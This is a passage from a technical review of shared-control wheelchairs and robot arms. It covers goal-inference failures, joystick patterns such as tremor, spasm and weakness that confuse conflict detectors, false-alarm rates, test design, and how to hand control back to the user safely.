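In two later studies with physical robot arms and joysticks, users struggled with software that had no suitable goal on its list. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to grasp an object behind and between two others. The software's list held only the two objects in front. The software scored each one by how well the user's command pointed towards it (weight 0.3) and how close the gripper was to it (weight 0.7).

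These scores depend so heavily on closeness that, if distances are in metres, an object 5 centimetres away scores 0.97 when the user pushes directly towards it and still scores 0.37 when they push directly away from it. The software was always highly confident in one wrong object or the other, and as it alternated between them, one participant said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Normalisation didn't cause this failure, because the scores don't have to sum to 1.

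On a seven-point scale, participants rated their frustration at 5.28 with this assistance and 1.61 when they steered unaided, and none of the 18 preferred it. They could finish the task only because the computer's share of control never went above 0.8. Belsare and colleagues added the missing goal by using a camera on the arm to build the list of goals from the objects in view, and frustration fell to 2.11. This helps when the goal is a visible object, but a wheelchair user may want to stop at an empty spot by a window.

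*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) gives an example in which a user steered a robot arm towards a drawer, but the software's list of possible goals held only a notepad and a roll of tape. The software gradually assigned high confidence to the notepad, and the arm got stuck as the user pushed towards the drawer and the software kept resisting.

Their own detector is a neural network that learns to distinguish the person's past inputs from distorted copies of them, without using costs or a list of goals. Based on the network's output, the computer gives more assistance when the input is familiar and returns control to the user when it is unlike anything recorded. A chair could build such a record over weeks of driving through the same flat, but it would also withdraw help from a user who drove unusually badly one day.

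Jonnavittula and colleagues compared this detector with CASA on kitchen tasks such as pouring soup and stirring a pan. Ten people without disabilities used a joystick, and the computer's share of control never exceeded 0.6. The researchers measured opposing time, the fraction of a trial in which the assistance pointed against the user's command. Opposing time was significantly higher with CASA on all three tasks that both methods had already learned. Training for each set of tasks took more than eight hours with CASA and less than ten minutes with the new method.

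CASA's disadvantage may be smaller on a wheelchair. It needed long training to learn a cost function for stirring, whereas a wheelchair can compute the cost of driving to a door from a map. The team that built the competing method also ran the comparison. Still, the comparison shows that CASA can work against a user even when it has learned the user's task.

The same work calculates how far from the wanted goal an arm can end up if the detector fails. It assumes that the arm moves along a single line, and that the user and the computer each command a speed proportional to the distance left to their own goal. If the computer assigns full confidence to the wrong goal, its share of control stays at the cap, and the arm stops where the two commands cancel. With a cap of 0.6 and goals a metre apart, the arm stops 60 centimetres from the user's goal. A lower cap reduces this distance but gives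 the user less help on ordinary trips.

### What a wheelchair version would need

No published study seems to have used CASA on a wheelchair. The formula would apply unchanged, but the designer would have to work out the costs differently.

#### Path costs in a map

A wheelchair has to go around walls and furniture, so the distance to a goal should be measured along the shortest drivable route rather than in a straight line. If a goal is 6 metres away by that route, and the user drives 3 metres to a place where it is still 5 metres away, the excess distance is 3 + 5 − 6 = 2 metres.

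Planning new routes to every goal at every time step is slow. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) reports that a method of this kind took up to 30 times as long as its own. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* describes computing route costs in advance as a practical alternative, which should be easy on a wheelchair. For each goal, the software can search outwards through the map once and store the cost of reaching that goal from every position. It needs to repeat the search only when furniture moves or a door closes.

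*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also starts from planned costs, but converts them into a score from 0 to 1 for each goal, where 1 means that the observed actions fit a lowest-cost plan. Because the method calculates these scores before normalising over the goals, a chair could check whether all of them were low, although the method itself uses them to find the most likely goal.

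#### Turning and waiting

A wheelchair has to turn before it can drive sideways, so the most efficient path must include the turns. Otherwise, a user who turns on the spot to face the desk will seem to be wasting time.

The choice of cost also determines how β changes when the user stops. Suppose someone drives towards the kitchen for ten steps with an excess cost of 1, then waits for ten steps, 5 metres from the door, while a crowd clears. If the cost is path length, waiting adds nothing to it. The number of steps doubles, β rises from 5 to 10, and the software becomes more confident while the user does nothing. If the cost is the distance to the goal added up at every step, waiting adds 10 × 5 = 50 to the excess cost. β falls to 0.38, and the software treats the kitchen as a poor explanation, although the user still wants to go there. Leaving out the time steps without a command would avoid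 both errors, but the software would then also ignore a user who had let go in protest.

#### A user who reacts to the chair

CASA's user model treats the path as the user's choice, but under shared control the computer chooses part of it. The example cost function that Zurek and colleagues give for reaching a place depends only on the robot's positions. So if the chair is pulling towards the kitchen, its positions fit a trip there whatever the user does with the joystick.

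This can prevent the user from changing course. In the earlier calculation of steering against the chair, the user needed an α of 0.375 to stop it from turning towards the wrong door. CASA gives the user a lower α than that when β is above about 2.7. A user who has followed the route to the kitchen for a while and then wants to turn off towards the balcony may be unable to steer the chair far enough from the route to raise the excess cost. β then stays high, which keeps the user's authority low.

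Jonnavittula and colleagues avoid a similar loop by inferring the task from the user's commands rather than the robot's assistance. A wheelchair could likewise calculate where the joystick alone would have taken it and use that path for the costs. But the user's commands also depend on what the chair does. Someone who oversteers to cancel an unwanted turn will seem to want a sharper turn than they do, and someone happy to let the chair drive may give no input at all.

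The user's input also depends on how much they know about the computer's choice. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compared several ways of showing users the robot's inferred goal, with the same controller and inference method throughout. The predicted goal switched significantly less often with every type of feedback than with none. The researchers attribute this to how people adjusted their joystick inputs. A β calibrated on a chair that displays its goal may therefore be wrong for one that doesn't.

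### Robots that apply β to people walking nearby

Before CASA, the idea was used in navigation to predict where other people would walk. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) estimated β for people walking near a small flying robot. When β fell, the robot's predictions spread out and it kept further from the person. The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the robot's flight around them, comparing an estimated β with a fixed low value (0.05) and a fixed high one (10).

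In one test, people walked to two goals on the robot's list and then to one that wasn't. All three versions kept a similar distance from the person, but the one that estimated β finished several seconds sooner. In another test, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot had no record of. The detour also made them look less rational to the robot, although their goal was on its list. On a wheelchair, too, a low β could come from an obstacle that only the user has seen.

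Fisac and colleagues also give older observations less weight over time, which CASA's formula doesn't do. This would help a user who changes their mind. Suppose someone drives towards the kitchen for 40 steps with an excess cost of 1, so that β is 20 and their share is 0.05. They then turn towards the balcony, and each step adds 2 to the excess cost. Under CASA's formula, their share takes 12 steps to reach a half, and they regain full control after 38. If they had headed for the balcony from the start, they would have had full control throughout. Using only the last ten steps would shorten the delay, but it would also make β fluctuate more.

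*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) later made such predictions much faster. The software keeps a joint belief over goals and three values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 in the paper's example), so evidence that fits no goal well can raise the probability of a low β instead of only favouring the goal that fits least badly. It makes predictions 125 times a second on a graphics processor, and the paper reports a 300-fold speed-up over equivalent methods on an ordinary processor. The researchers tested it on a robot moving among several people.

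Both systems predict the movements of bystanders, and Fisac and colleagues explicitly assume that the person doesn't react to the robot. A wheelchair user reacts to every movement of the chair. Also, a wrongly low β makes a flying robot take a wider path, but it leaves a wheelchair user without help, perhaps halfway through a doorway.

### Doing without a fixed list

Other recent systems try to make a missing goal less likely. *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation* (2024) uses a fixed number of recent commands to calculate a probability for every position the robot can reach, and sets the blending weight from its confidence in the estimate. On a wheelchair, the possible goals would then include the window and the balcony as well as the doors. The method still assumes that the user is going somewhere, so it would also estimate a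 most likely destination for a user who is only testing the chair.

*GUIDER* (2026) takes a similar approach for robot arms, assigning probabilities to the feasible ways of grasping the objects in front of the arm. In wheelchair research, *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference* learns groups of similar driving patterns from recorded trips. Uncertainty about which group the current driving belongs to could be a reason not to assist.

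Fixed lists of goals are still common, however. *WoRD* (2026), which uses noisy measurements to infer where a moving agent is heading, calculates probabilities over a finite set of waypoints known in advance.

Some researchers now use vision-language models, AI models that interpret images and text together, to guess the user's goal from camera images. These models can suggest goals that aren't on a predefined list. But *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes that their top guess often switches back and forth, and that their confidence can be unreliable even when their predictions are accurate. If a chair used such a model's confidence to decide how much control to give the user, it could swing between two doors while the user held the joystick still.

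## Opposing input without a wrong goal, and wrong goals without opposing input

A detector can mistake ordinary steering for an objection to the goal, and it can miss a wrong goal because the user never steers against the chair. People steer against a chair for many reasons other than a wrong goal. The table lists common ones, each with a check that might distinguish it from a real goal conflict. The checks follow from how each cause works, but no study seems to have tried them for this purpose on a wheelchair.

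| Cause | What the joystick shows | What could separate it from a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tremor | Regular swings, 4 to 11 a second | Its frequency, and an average close to zero |
| Spasm | A sudden jump, often to the end of the stick's travel | The push stays the same when the chair responds to it |
| Slip | One wrong input among right ones | It doesn't recur |
| Habitual oversteer | Too much turn, then a correction the other way | The same pattern in manual driving |
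| Weak input | Little or late turning, sometimes on one side only | The same pattern in manual driving |
| Different route | Opposition that ends once the chair has passed an obstacle | Another good route to the same goal fits the input |
| Different speed | Opposition on the forward axis only | The turning commands agree |
| Resistance to collision avoidance | A push towards a nearby object | The user agrees with the goal-seeking part of the command |
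| Hazard the user hasn't seen | The user holds the old course as the chair leaves it | Opposition starts with the avoidance and stops when the user sees the hazard |
| Practice or exploration | Short pushes in many directions | The pushes favour no destination and become rarer with use |

### Tremor, spasms and slips

Hand tremor is much faster than deliberate steering. *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics* gives the usual range of tremor as 4 to 11 hertz (cycles per second) and proposes detecting it with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies.

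The software has to read the stick often enough for this to work. The chair in that study reports the stick's position 50 times a second, which is ample. A detector that takes only ten readings a second, like the accumulator described earlier, can register a tremor as an objection. If the hand swings exactly ten times a second, every reading falls at the same point in the swing, and the tremor looks like a steady push to one side. At 9.8 swings a second, the readings stay on each side for 2.5 seconds at a time, so a large tremor could satisfy a 1.5-second timer. Averaging the faster readings before passing them to the detector largely prevents this.

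*A New Input Device for Spastics Based on Strain Gauge* warns that a user's hand can cramp around the joystick, with a risk of injury, and that cramp-like movements can make a wheelchair uncontrollable. The paper treats this as a reason to redesign the stick, but it also matters for detection, because a cramp may outlast any dwell time. Someone who wants the door on the left should stop steering left once the chair faces it, whereas a cramped hand keeps pushing. To check this, the chair has to follow the push for a moment, which isn't safe next to a kerb.

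The most detailed study of slips, *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall), used a sip-and-puff straw instead of a joystick. It distinguishes the action a person intends from the action the device measures. The straw recognised four signals, a hard or soft sip and a hard or soft puff. Two moved a simulated robot, and the other two switched which of its movements the straw controlled. Fatigue, stress, saliva in the straw and the difficulty of regulating breath made wrong signals likely.

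Ten people first did two short tests so the software could learn how often each person misremembered what a signal did and how often they produced one signal when they meant another. They then steered the robot along a set route on a screen. The software combined each person's error rates with the sensible next move on the route to estimate what the person had meant. If it was confident that a signal was a slip, one version blocked the signal and another replaced it with the intended one.

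Replacing slips worked best, with the shortest times and significantly more trials completed within the 50-second limit. Blocking slips cut the number of switches to five, the minimum for the task, while people who finished without help made up to three times as many. But blocking also gave the longest times, longer even than no help.

The software could recognise slips because it knew the route. With the wrong goal, a chair using the same reasoning would treat a real objection as a slip. Suppose the chair assigns a 95% probability to the user wanting to turn right, and 10% of the user's inputs come out reversed. If the user steers left, the probability that they meant to is (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 32%. It rises to 81% after two left inputs in a row and 97% after three. The published method judges each input separately, so a chair would have to add this running calculation.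 The calculation also assumes that slips are independent of each other, which is not true of slips during a spasm.

### Drivers who always steer too much or too little

To imitate two common difficulties, Xi and Shino had ten volunteers drive a virtual chair along a corridor 1.2 metres wide and around a left turn. For insufficient input, a thumb splint limited how far the driver could push the stick to the left. For oversteering, the software tripled any turning input that stayed above 30% of the maximum for more than 0.3 seconds. They compared sample drives in both conditions with normal input.

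One driver with the splint could hardly give a turning signal. On the last practice run, the computer took over most of the turning after 2.7 seconds, while its forward speed stayed close to the driver's. A detector that measures the angle between commands would mistake a stick pointing straight ahead during a left turn for a refusal to turn. The splint would also hide a real objection, because a driver who can't push left can't resist an unwanted right turn. One-sided weakness can therefore cause false alarms on turns to one side and missed conflicts on turns to the other.

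Oversteering looks different because the corrections alternate. A driver who asks for a 35% turn gets the maximum after 0.3 seconds, then has to steer back, and may overshoot again. Separate totals for left and right would therefore rise and fall in turn.

The trial created both conditions with a splint and a line of code, so it can't show how people who have lived with weakness for years adapt their driving. Their ability also varies from day to day. Gillham and colleagues asked 11 powered wheelchair users to count their collisions and misjudged approaches on a good day and a bad day. In all, the users had to reverse and try again 37 times on the good day and 87 times on the bad day, although two of them couldn't drive at all on the bad day. Users also back up to escape a wrong goal, so a detector that counts backing up would raise more false alarms on bad days.

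The chair itself can cause steady counter-steering. Wheelchair technicians and dealers told the same researchers that an older chair may run straight on vinyl but veer on carpet, because its two motors carry different loads, and that joystick users compensate. The user holds the stick slightly to one side to go straight, and the software can recognise this offset because it recurs on the same floor whatever the destination.

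### Agreement on the goal but not on how to get there

Some earlier systems hand control back to the user whenever disagreement passes a threshold. *Robot Trajectron V2* argues that no theory justifies any particular threshold, and that input above it may still not express what the user wants, partly because several routes to a goal may be equally good.

The SmartWheeler allows for different routes to the same goal by giving each goal several intermediate targets. A detector could likewise compare the joystick with several good routes to the current goal and use the smallest gap. If the chair heads 40 degrees left of a pillar and the user steers 40 degrees right, the gap would fall from 80 degrees to almost nothing. *Robot Trajectron V2* suggests something similar for blending, because a weighted sum of "left" and "right" can steer straight into the pillar. It also notes that planning many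 routes takes a lot of computing.

People sometimes oppose a machine that has the right goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), a study of shared control, one user's input sometimes opposed both the assistance based on the robot's estimate of the goal and the assistance calculated for the known goal. The researchers concluded that the robot wasn't doing the task the way this person wanted. The person finished faster with this assistance than with ordinary blending, but preferred blending.

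Resistance to collision avoidance may be the most frequent false alarm, because wheelchair users often touch things on purpose. Of the 157 incidents that Gillham and colleagues' 11 users counted on a good day, 30 were deliberate collisions, 19 of them with doors, which people commonly push open with the chair. Two experienced users drove an ordinary powered chair for several days and pressed a button whenever they hit something. They recorded ten deliberate collisions in 11 hours of driving. A chair that tried to prevent each one would have opposed its user almost once per hour of driving, even with the right destination.

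Users also resist the chair's obstacle avoidance when they haven't seen the hazard, as in the simulator test with the hidden obstacle. Some do so repeatedly on one side. Gillham and colleagues list visual field neglect, in which a person fails to notice things in part of their view, among the symptoms of brain injury and Parkinson's disease. They suggest looking for it by comparing how closely a driver passes obstacles on each side. A detector could use these distances to give less weight to opposition on the neglected side, or the chair could show the user the obstacle and check whether the opposition stops.

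Practice changes joystick input too. *Assessment of Joystick control during the performance of powered wheelchair driving tasks* (Sorrento, Archambault and colleagues, 2011) set out to test whether measures of joystick control could distinguish new drivers from experienced ones. A chair could use such measures to tolerate more disagreement from a new user before concluding that its goal is wrong. It would also need to allow for users who are exploring, like the care-home resident who drove at obstacles to see what the chair would do.

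### Wrong goals that meet no resistance

Some lack of opposing input is unavoidable, because the routes to the right and wrong goals may start out the same. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) reports that the robot arm that got stuck between a drawer and a notepad moved in the correct direction at first, because both were in front of it. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for the wrong door, straight ahead, and the right one is 1.5 metres to its side. From 6 metres away, the directions to the two doors differ by only 14 degrees. The difference reaches 25 degrees, the average disagreement among the patients in Rome, when the chair is about 3.2 metres from the doors.

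Other users rely on the machine. Some participants in the *Hindsight Optimization* study realised that the arm was always helping and began to give it as little input as possible. This saves effort when the goal is right but leaves the software with little evidence when the goal is wrong. Three of Xi and Shino's ten volunteers were "passive" users, who kept the same pattern of input while the chair adapted to them, until the result resembled automatic driving. Some passive users still thought they were controlling the chair. The chair had the right destination throughout, so the study can't show what they would have done if the destination had been wrong.

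People may also fail to notice that they have lost control. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, a study of robot-arm control, some participants followed the arm's movements without realising they weren't in charge. This did no harm because the arm was doing what they wanted.

From the joystick, a user who gives in looks the same as one who agrees. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes a robot that estimates both the user's goal and how willing the user is to switch to a goal the robot rates as better. For example, when a user steers by joystick towards one bottle on a table, the robot tries to guide them to another while keeping their trust. If the robot's order for clearing the table really is better, a user who switches has made a good choice. With a wheelchair, only the user knows the right destination, and someone who stops resisting may have given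 up.

A system can also leave the user no way to give opposing input. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) simulated a robot arm that interpreted the user's input differently depending on its belief about the user's goal. While the robot was unsure, the input selected the goal. Once it was confident, the same input only adjusted how the arm approached that goal, so simulated users who changed their minds late could not switch to another. Training the system to keep more goals available solved this in simulation. A wheelchair that always treats left as left avoids this problem, but one that reinterprets joystick input near a doorway might not.

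Some users push against a wrong goal but can't sustain the force, and their fading input looks like agreement. Clinicians choosing a joystick ask whether the person has enough force "to initiate and sustain joystick deflection", according to RESNA's *Power Wheelchair Joystick Decision Making Tree*.

Stopping is ambiguous as well. Gillham and colleagues associate hesitation and stop-start driving with confusion, panic and agitation, any of which might come from a wrong goal or a crowded corridor. Asking users afterwards may not reveal the cause. Technicians and clinicians told Gillham and colleagues that some users never report trouble with their chair, perhaps because they fear losing it or have given up asking.

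### Detectors tuned on strong drivers

Suppose a detector, tested on able-bodied volunteers, requires an opposing push of at least 0.5 of the stick's travel for 1.5 seconds. A volunteer who holds 0.8 for three seconds triggers it, but someone who can reach only 0.4 never does. The detector also misses an objection from someone who starts at 0.7 but weakens by 0.2 every second, because the push falls below the threshold after one second.

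These users are also likely to get the most assistance, which means a smaller α and a chair that is harder to resist. The detector is then least reliable for the users most affected by the chair's mistakes.

Settings that make a chair easier to drive can also hide the user's objections. Alberta Health Services' *Maximizing Use of Standard Power Wheelchair Joystick* (2019) lists tremor damping, joystick throw (how far the stick has to move) and centre deadband (a zone around the centre where moving the stick has no effect) among the settings that clinicians should review. A wide deadband keeps a trembling hand from moving the chair, but it also blocks gentle pushes from someone too weak to move the stick past it. Some users with weak hands have chairs that reach full speed at half the stick's travel, so the detector has to scale its readings to that shorter range.

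A signal that tracks difficulty in uninjured people may track it less well in disabled drivers. Nejati Javaremi and Argall found that the time a robot-arm task took had a correlation of 0.55 with its perceived difficulty among uninjured people, but only 0.29 among people with spinal cord injuries. Time therefore accounted for about 30% and 8% of the variation in perceived difficulty, respectively. The injured participants were also older, 45 on average against 27, which may explain part of the gap.

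But the two groups' input was mostly similar, except in how often people gave commands with the joystick, the device that matters here. The researchers thought that software relying only on input measures could probably learn from both groups together. *Evaluation of an exercise-enabling control interface for powered wheelchair users* gives another reason not to assume large differences. In this feasibility study, drivers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles, did not differ significantly from unimpaired drivers in speed or path error when both used a joystick. With a new interface designed to exercise the arms, the drivers with the disease were slower and less accurate.

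Neither study measured how people resist a machine. Ordinary driving may need little strength, so two people who drive equally well could differ greatly in how long they can hold the joystick against an unwanted turn.

Adapting a detector to its user seems possible. In *Preliminary evaluation of a variable compliance joystick for people with multiple sclerosis* (2014), participants drove better with joystick software customised for them than with the standard version. Adjusting for fatigue helped particularly in isometric mode, where the stick senses force and barely moves. The same adjustment could lower a detector's threshold as the user tires, but this would cause more false alarms.

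### How many alarms would be right

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if wrong goals are rare. Suppose 2% of trips have a wrong goal, and the detector catches 90% of these but also fires on 10% of the other trips. These figures are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones. In 1,000 trips, the detector would catch 18 of the 20 wrong goals and fire on 98 of the 980 correct trips, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, about 16%, would be right.

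For someone who makes ten trips a day, that is roughly seven false alarms a week and one right one. Changing the assumptions shows what matters most:

| Trips with a wrong goal | Wrong goals caught | Correct trips with a false alarm | Right alarms per 1,000 trips | False alarms per 1,000 trips | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 2% | 100% | 10% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
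| 2% | 90% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth makes most alarms right, while catching every wrong goal barely raises the share that are right. One way to cut false alarms is to require two checks to agree. If each check fires on 90% of wrong goals and 10% of correct trips, and their errors are independent, both fire on 81% of wrong goals and 1% of correct trips, and 62% of alarms are right. The errors may not be independent, though, because an unsteady hand can increase the measured disagreement and also lower β, the situational confidence, and so may trigger both checks at once.

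With the original figures, only 2 of the 884 trips without an alarm have a wrong goal. If a weak user's objections set off the detector only 30% of the time, 14 of the 896 trips without an alarm have a wrong goal, or 1.6%. That is only slightly lower than the 2% rate across all trips, so the absence of an alarm is almost no reassurance for this user.

### What a proper test needs

To measure these rates, researchers have to send the chair to wrong places on purpose. Before each trip, the participant would choose a destination and the researchers would record it without telling the software. On some trips they would give the chair a different goal. They can't infer the participant's destination from pushes on the stick, because the test is meant to find out what those pushes mean. Participants who change their mind would need a way to signal it, such as a button like the ones Gillham and colleagues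 gave their two drivers to mark collisions, or a spoken word for those who can't press one. A researcher would also need a way to stop the chair.

It is hard to choose how often the chair should pursue the wrong goal in a test. If it does so on 2% of trips, collecting 50 conflicts takes 2,500 trips. At 20%, 250 trips are enough, but participants would probably learn to expect mistakes and object sooner than they would at home. The higher rate also makes alarms more likely to be right. If a detector catches 90% of wrong goals and raises false alarms on 10% of other trips, 69% of its alarms would be right in such a test, against 16% in everyday use. Researchers should therefore recalculate the result for the everyday rate.

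The detection delay should be measured from the moment the chair leaves the route to the true goal, since the joystick input can't show a conflict before then. The results have to include missed conflicts, for example by reporting the share detected within one, two and five seconds. Otherwise a detector that catches only the most forceful opposing input will seem fastest.

False alarms should be reported per hour of driving, because a rate per trip depends on how long the trips are. With three-minute trips, false alarms on 10% of them come to about two an hour. Measuring a low rate takes many hours of ordinary driving. If a detector raises no false alarm in ten hours, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 an hour, at 95% confidence.

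Recording that much driving at home is feasible. In *SenseJoy, a pluggable solution for assessing user behavior* (2019), Rabreau, Chevallier and colleagues describe motion sensors that fit on a joystick without taking it apart. They estimate the joystick's commands from 39 sensor readings a second. They tried the system with eight drivers, one with paralysis on one side and one with cerebral palsy. A detector test would also have to record the computer's commands.

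Studies should include participants with tremor, spasms, weakness and fatigue, and report results separately for each group. If a detector catches 90% of conflicts among strong drivers and 30% among weak ones, and one participant in ten is weak, the overall figure is still 84%. The hospital trial in Rome showed that recruiting such participants is possible, and *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* is a more recent example.

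No published study seems to meet all these conditions. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* comes close in one respect, because it deliberately made the robot guess wrong. Eight students controlled a robot arm with their own body movements and always had to grasp the farther of two objects. On some tasks, the software assumed they wanted the nearer one until their movements clearly favoured the other. Tasks with a wrong guess took 30 seconds longer. When the arm confidently headed for the wrong object, people quickly moved against it, and the researchers argue that software could detect this early. They illustrated the idea with recorded movements but did not test a detector.

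Zurek and colleagues deliberately used goals missing from their simulated arm's set of known goals, and Al-Saadi and colleagues gave their box-carrying robot the wrong target. Neither group reported any disabled participants. The wheelchair trials with disabled drivers, such as the one in Rome, gave the chair and the driver the same destination.

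## Giving control back to the user

When a detector reports a conflict, the chair can withdraw its goal-directed assistance and let the user steer, which is called release. Release is a sensible first step because it requires only a suspicion that something is wrong, not knowledge of where the user wants to go. It also has to be mild, because most alarms may be false, and each false alarm takes help away from a user who was happy with it.

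### How much to withdraw

The most complete way to give control back is to switch off all assistance, including collision avoidance. LUCI, a commercial add-on that slows or stops a powered wheelchair near obstacles and drop-offs, allows this. According to the company's account in Mobility Management (2021), a button above the joystick turns off both protections for 20 seconds, or until the user presses it again. The company says users sometimes need to push things open with the footplate, pull up until they touch the dashboard of a van, or jam the chair against a surface to transfer safely. The sensors also make mistakes, and the company put the rate of false alarms that would make an experienced user press the button at about 4%.

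LUCI has no destination, so anyone who presses the button is objecting to collision avoidance. If the user objects only to the goal, switching off collision avoidance too removes protection they may still want. That protection helps even good drivers. *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) tested a chair that steered around obstacles, or stopped about 15 centimetres short of them, but had no goal. The 23 participants all used powered wheelchairs as their main way of getting around, and the researchers excluded people who had trouble driving safely. Each person drove three circuits with and without the assistance, not knowing when it was on.

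On the hardest circuit, where some passages were only 13 centimetres wider than the chair, 61% of participants hit something without assistance and 39% with it. The average number of collisions fell from 2 to 0.65, although five people collided more often with assistance. The assistance added about five seconds to a drive of almost three minutes. It made no significant difference to collisions on the two easier circuits.

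When the wheelchair seems to be pursuing the wrong goal, there is reason to drop only the goal-seeking part of the computer's command and leave collision avoidance on, as the SmartWheeler's software did when none of its goals were reachable.

The chair can also reduce the computer's share of control without removing it entirely. In the earlier example, where the computer turns right at 0.6 radians per second, raising the user's authority from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the left turn they must command to go straight from 0.6 to 0.15. If the alarm was false, the user still gets a fifth of the computer's command, so a partial release suits doubtful alarms. The confidence-based rule that sets authority from β and the CoNav Chair's rule based on recent joystick inputs also adjust control by degrees. But under the CoNav Chair's rule, as Xu and colleagues describe it, the user's weight would fall again once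 they stopped making inputs, and the chair would turn back towards the old destination.

### The hold-off flag

Of the wheelchairs described here, the one with Nguyen and colleagues' force-feedback joystick has the most fully specified rules for giving control back to the user. In normal assistance, the motors help the user move the stick the way they seem to want. When the software predicts a collision, it switches to obstacle guidance, and the motors push the stick towards a clear path. If the software confirms a conflict, it returns to normal assistance and sets the flag described earlier, which keeps obstacle guidance off until the software no longer predicts the collision.

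Without the flag, the software would predict the same collision at its next calculation, a hundredth of a second later, and switch guidance back on. The user would then have to resist for another 1.5 seconds to regain control.

The release is only partial. In normal assistance, the motors still supply about half the torque needed to move the stick, but they now push in the same direction as the user. However, the system no longer avoids collisions after the release. In the simulator test, the software was right about the hidden obstacle, and after the release the motors were set to help the participant along the original route towards it.

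The published logic has two other weaknesses. One flag covers every obstacle, so if the software predicts a collision with a second obstacle before the first is out of the way, the user gets no guidance about the second. The prediction also assumes that the user will hold the joystick in its current position, so a brief swerve can clear the flag, and guidance will restart when the user steers back.

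### The lurch and the fade

A user who has been steering against the chair is usually holding the stick further over than they would without assistance. If the assistance stops suddenly, their whole command reaches the wheels. In the example, the user holding +0.6 radians per second to go straight suddenly turns left at 0.6. If they take 0.3 seconds to react, the chair turns about 10 degrees before they correct it. After another half metre at that angle, it is 9 centimetres off line, which is more than the 5 centimetres or so of clearance on each side in the narrowest doorway in Carlson and Demiris's office.

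The lurch is worse for users with less authority. At α = 0.375, where the user must hold the stick hard left to go straight, the chair swings 17 degrees in 0.3 seconds. A real chair's motors take time to respond, so these figures are upper limits.

The same thing happens on the forward axis. With equal weights, if a user is holding the stick back to cancel a forward command of 0.6 metres per second and the system suddenly gives up control, the chair will reverse at that speed and travel up to 18 centimetres before the user reacts.

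On a force-feedback joystick, the user can feel control being returned. Nguyen and colleagues report a sudden drop in torque when their software stops opposing the user. In the earlier example, the stick leans 10 degrees left while the hand pushes left at 0.35 newton-metres and the motors push right at 0.15. If the motors cut out and the hand keeps pushing as hard, the stick moves to 17.5 degrees, close to the 20-degree limit of their joystick. The participant also felt a drop on the turning axis at the three obstacles where there was no conflict, because the motors had been helping and then stopped. A sudden switch can therefore jolt the user even when there is no conflict.

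The obvious remedy is to fade the assistance out. The table compares a sudden release with a steady drop in the computer's share from half to zero over one second. In both cases the user holds the stick in the same position.

| Stick position | What the user wants | Release | Turn after 0.3 s | Turn after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 left | To go straight | Sudden | 10° | 34° |
| 0.6 left | To go straight | Faded | 1.5° | 17° |
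| 1.0 left | To turn left as fast as possible | Sudden | 17° | 57° |
| 1.0 left | To turn left as fast as possible | Faded | 5.5° | 34° |

Fading control back to the user over one second gives someone who wants to go straight time to ease off the stick, but someone trying to turn away from a kerb or a child turns 23 degrees less in that second. The fade also adds to the dwell time. After a 1.5-second wait and a one-second fade, a chair moving at 0.6 metres per second has travelled 1.5 metres since the user began to object. A user who lets go of the stick rolls another 15 centimetres during the fade.

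Research on cars mostly favours gradual handover. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) studied cooperative adaptive cruise control, in which a car automatically follows the one ahead, and found that raising the driver's authority steadily gave a smoother takeover than handing over all at once. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) proposes capping the driver's authority at 30%, then 60%, then 90% or 100%, as the driver shows they can take over.

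Those limits make sense for a driver who has not been steering. A wheelchair user in a goal conflict is already steering, and in the example they need an authority of at least 37.5% to stop the chair turning towards the wrong door. With a first stage of 30%, the chair would keep turning towards that door even with the joystick pushed fully the other way.

A compromise would be to return steering control gradually but let any attempt to stop take effect immediately. The chair would halt if the user centred the stick or pulled it back, and would reverse only if they then pulled back again. This would avoid both the 15-centimetre roll and the sudden reversing. No wheelchair study seems to have compared sudden and gradual release of control after a conflict.

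### Assistance that acts only for safety

Minimal-intervention shared control does not use a goal. The computer carries out the user's command unless that would be unsafe, and then changes it as little as possible.

Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, built a controller that repeats four steps 60 to 100 times a second:

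1. It lays out about 10,000 possible commands, spread evenly over everything the user could ask for.
2. It predicts how the machine would move under each command over the next 25 or 30 time steps.
3. It discards every command that would break a safety limit.
4. It sends the remaining command that is closest to the user's.

On a two-axis joystick, 10,000 commands would form a 100 by 100 grid, so a safe command would change by no more than about 1% of full deflection on each axis. The user would be unlikely to notice this change.

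Twenty people tried the controller on two simulated machines, a balancing robot and a race car. They drove each machine ten times with assistance and ten times without. They could go wherever they liked, as long as the robot didn't fall over and the car stayed on the road. With assistance, they avoided failure significantly more often and for longer on both machines (p < 0.005). On average, they preferred the assistance and didn't find it frustrating. But the study compared the controller only with no assistance, so it doesn't show whether a controller with a goal would have frustrated them more.

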